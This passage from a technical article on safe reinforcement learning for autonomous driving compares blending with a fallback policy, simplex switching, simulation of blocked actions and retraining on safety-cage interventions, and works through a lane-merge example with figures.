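The software learns *p* along with the policy, and a larger *p* makes the intervention come later. With half the margin left, the fallback's weight *λ* is 27% for *p* = 2 and 5% for *p* = 6. If the controller proposes to hold its speed and the fallback would brake at 8 m/s², a weight of 27% produces braking of about 2.2 m/s².

As long as *λ* is below 1, a change in the controller's proposal still changes what the vehicle does, so the controller can learn which proposals are better. Random exploration also shrinks near the safety limit, where it would be most dangerous, and at the limit the fallback takes over completely.

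Cao and colleagues tested blending on four simulated tasks, none involving a car, with five training runs each. On a quadrotor task, blending earned an average return of 741 with no safety violations, while a simplex monitor that switched abruptly earned an average return of 17.5 with 50 violations. On a glucose-control task, both methods avoided all violations, and the simplex monitor earned a slightly higher return.

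In another test, the fallback worked against the task. A cart had to balance a pole at a target position, but the fallback always steered it towards the centre. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre, the controller with abrupt switching stopped improving after about 20,000 steps and kept triggering interventions. With blending, it continued to learn and needed the fallback less and less.

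In the merge example, blending would reduce the loss from a false alarm. If a false alarm produces a weight of 30% and the loss is proportional to the weight, the merge earns 0.85 instead of 0.5. Without a penalty, the controller would keep merging even if every merge triggered a false alarm. But blending doesn't help with missed hazards, because a monitor that overestimates the safety margin also sets *λ* too low. Cao and colleagues add that an overly conservative model can still limit exploration.

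Blending is also less suitable when an obstacle can be avoided in two very different ways. If the controller proposes to pass a van on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, averaging the two steers the vehicle straight at the van. The mathematics guarantees only that the vehicle can carry out the mixed action, so the fallback must still take over fully at the safety limit.

### Simulating what the monitor prevented

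A fixed penalty punishes the controller equally for false alarms and prevented crashes because the training program cannot distinguish them. Phan and colleagues proposed simulating the outcome of a rejected action, which could separate the two.

In the merge example, an accurate simulation of a falsely flagged merge shows it ending safely, with a reward of 1.0. When the monitor catches a real hazard, the simulation shows a crash, with a penalty of 50. If the controller learned from these results alone, it would value the safe merge at 1.0 and the risky one at 0.176, whatever the monitor's error rates. It would then choose the safe merge even with no penalty for interventions.

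This removes the controller's over-caution, but the monitor still raises false alarms on the road. If it interrupts 60% of merges, each attempt actually earns only 0.7 on average, and waiting would earn more. Developers could therefore use the simulation only to decide which interventions to penalise. With a penalty of 10 for confirmed hazards and none for false alarms, the risky merge is worth 0.95, so the controller chooses the safe one. It also keeps merging until false alarms affect 40% of its attempts.

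Simulating a blocked action can show whether the alarm was false only if the simulation is more accurate than the monitor. If the monitor mistook a crash barrier for a car in the lane, a simulation based on the same measurements will also show a collision and make the false alarm look correct. The simulation also has to predict how other drivers would have reacted to a merge that the monitor prevented. And simulating only blocked actions can't reveal hazards the monitor missed.

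### Retraining on violations

Before Kuutti and colleagues used safety cages during training, they used them to correct a finished controller. They trained a network on examples of good driving and let it drive with the cages on. Whenever a cage intervened, they recorded the situation and the braking the cage applied. They then retrained the network on these corrections, which made it more robust.

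Training the controller to copy the monitor's interventions gives it a better action to learn instead of just a penalty, but the controller also learns from false alarms. If only one alarm in ten is for a real hazard, nine out of ten new examples teach the controller to brake when it doesn't need to. Someone would have to check the examples before training, by hand or by replaying each situation without the monitor.

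Hazards the monitor misses produce no training examples. To find them, developers can let the controller drive in a simulator while the monitor records alarms without intervening, and collect the crashes that happened without an alarm. Retraining the controller on these crashes would target the hazards the monitor doesn't protect against, and could raise the monitor's coverage. Like any retraining, it could also create new failures elsewhere.
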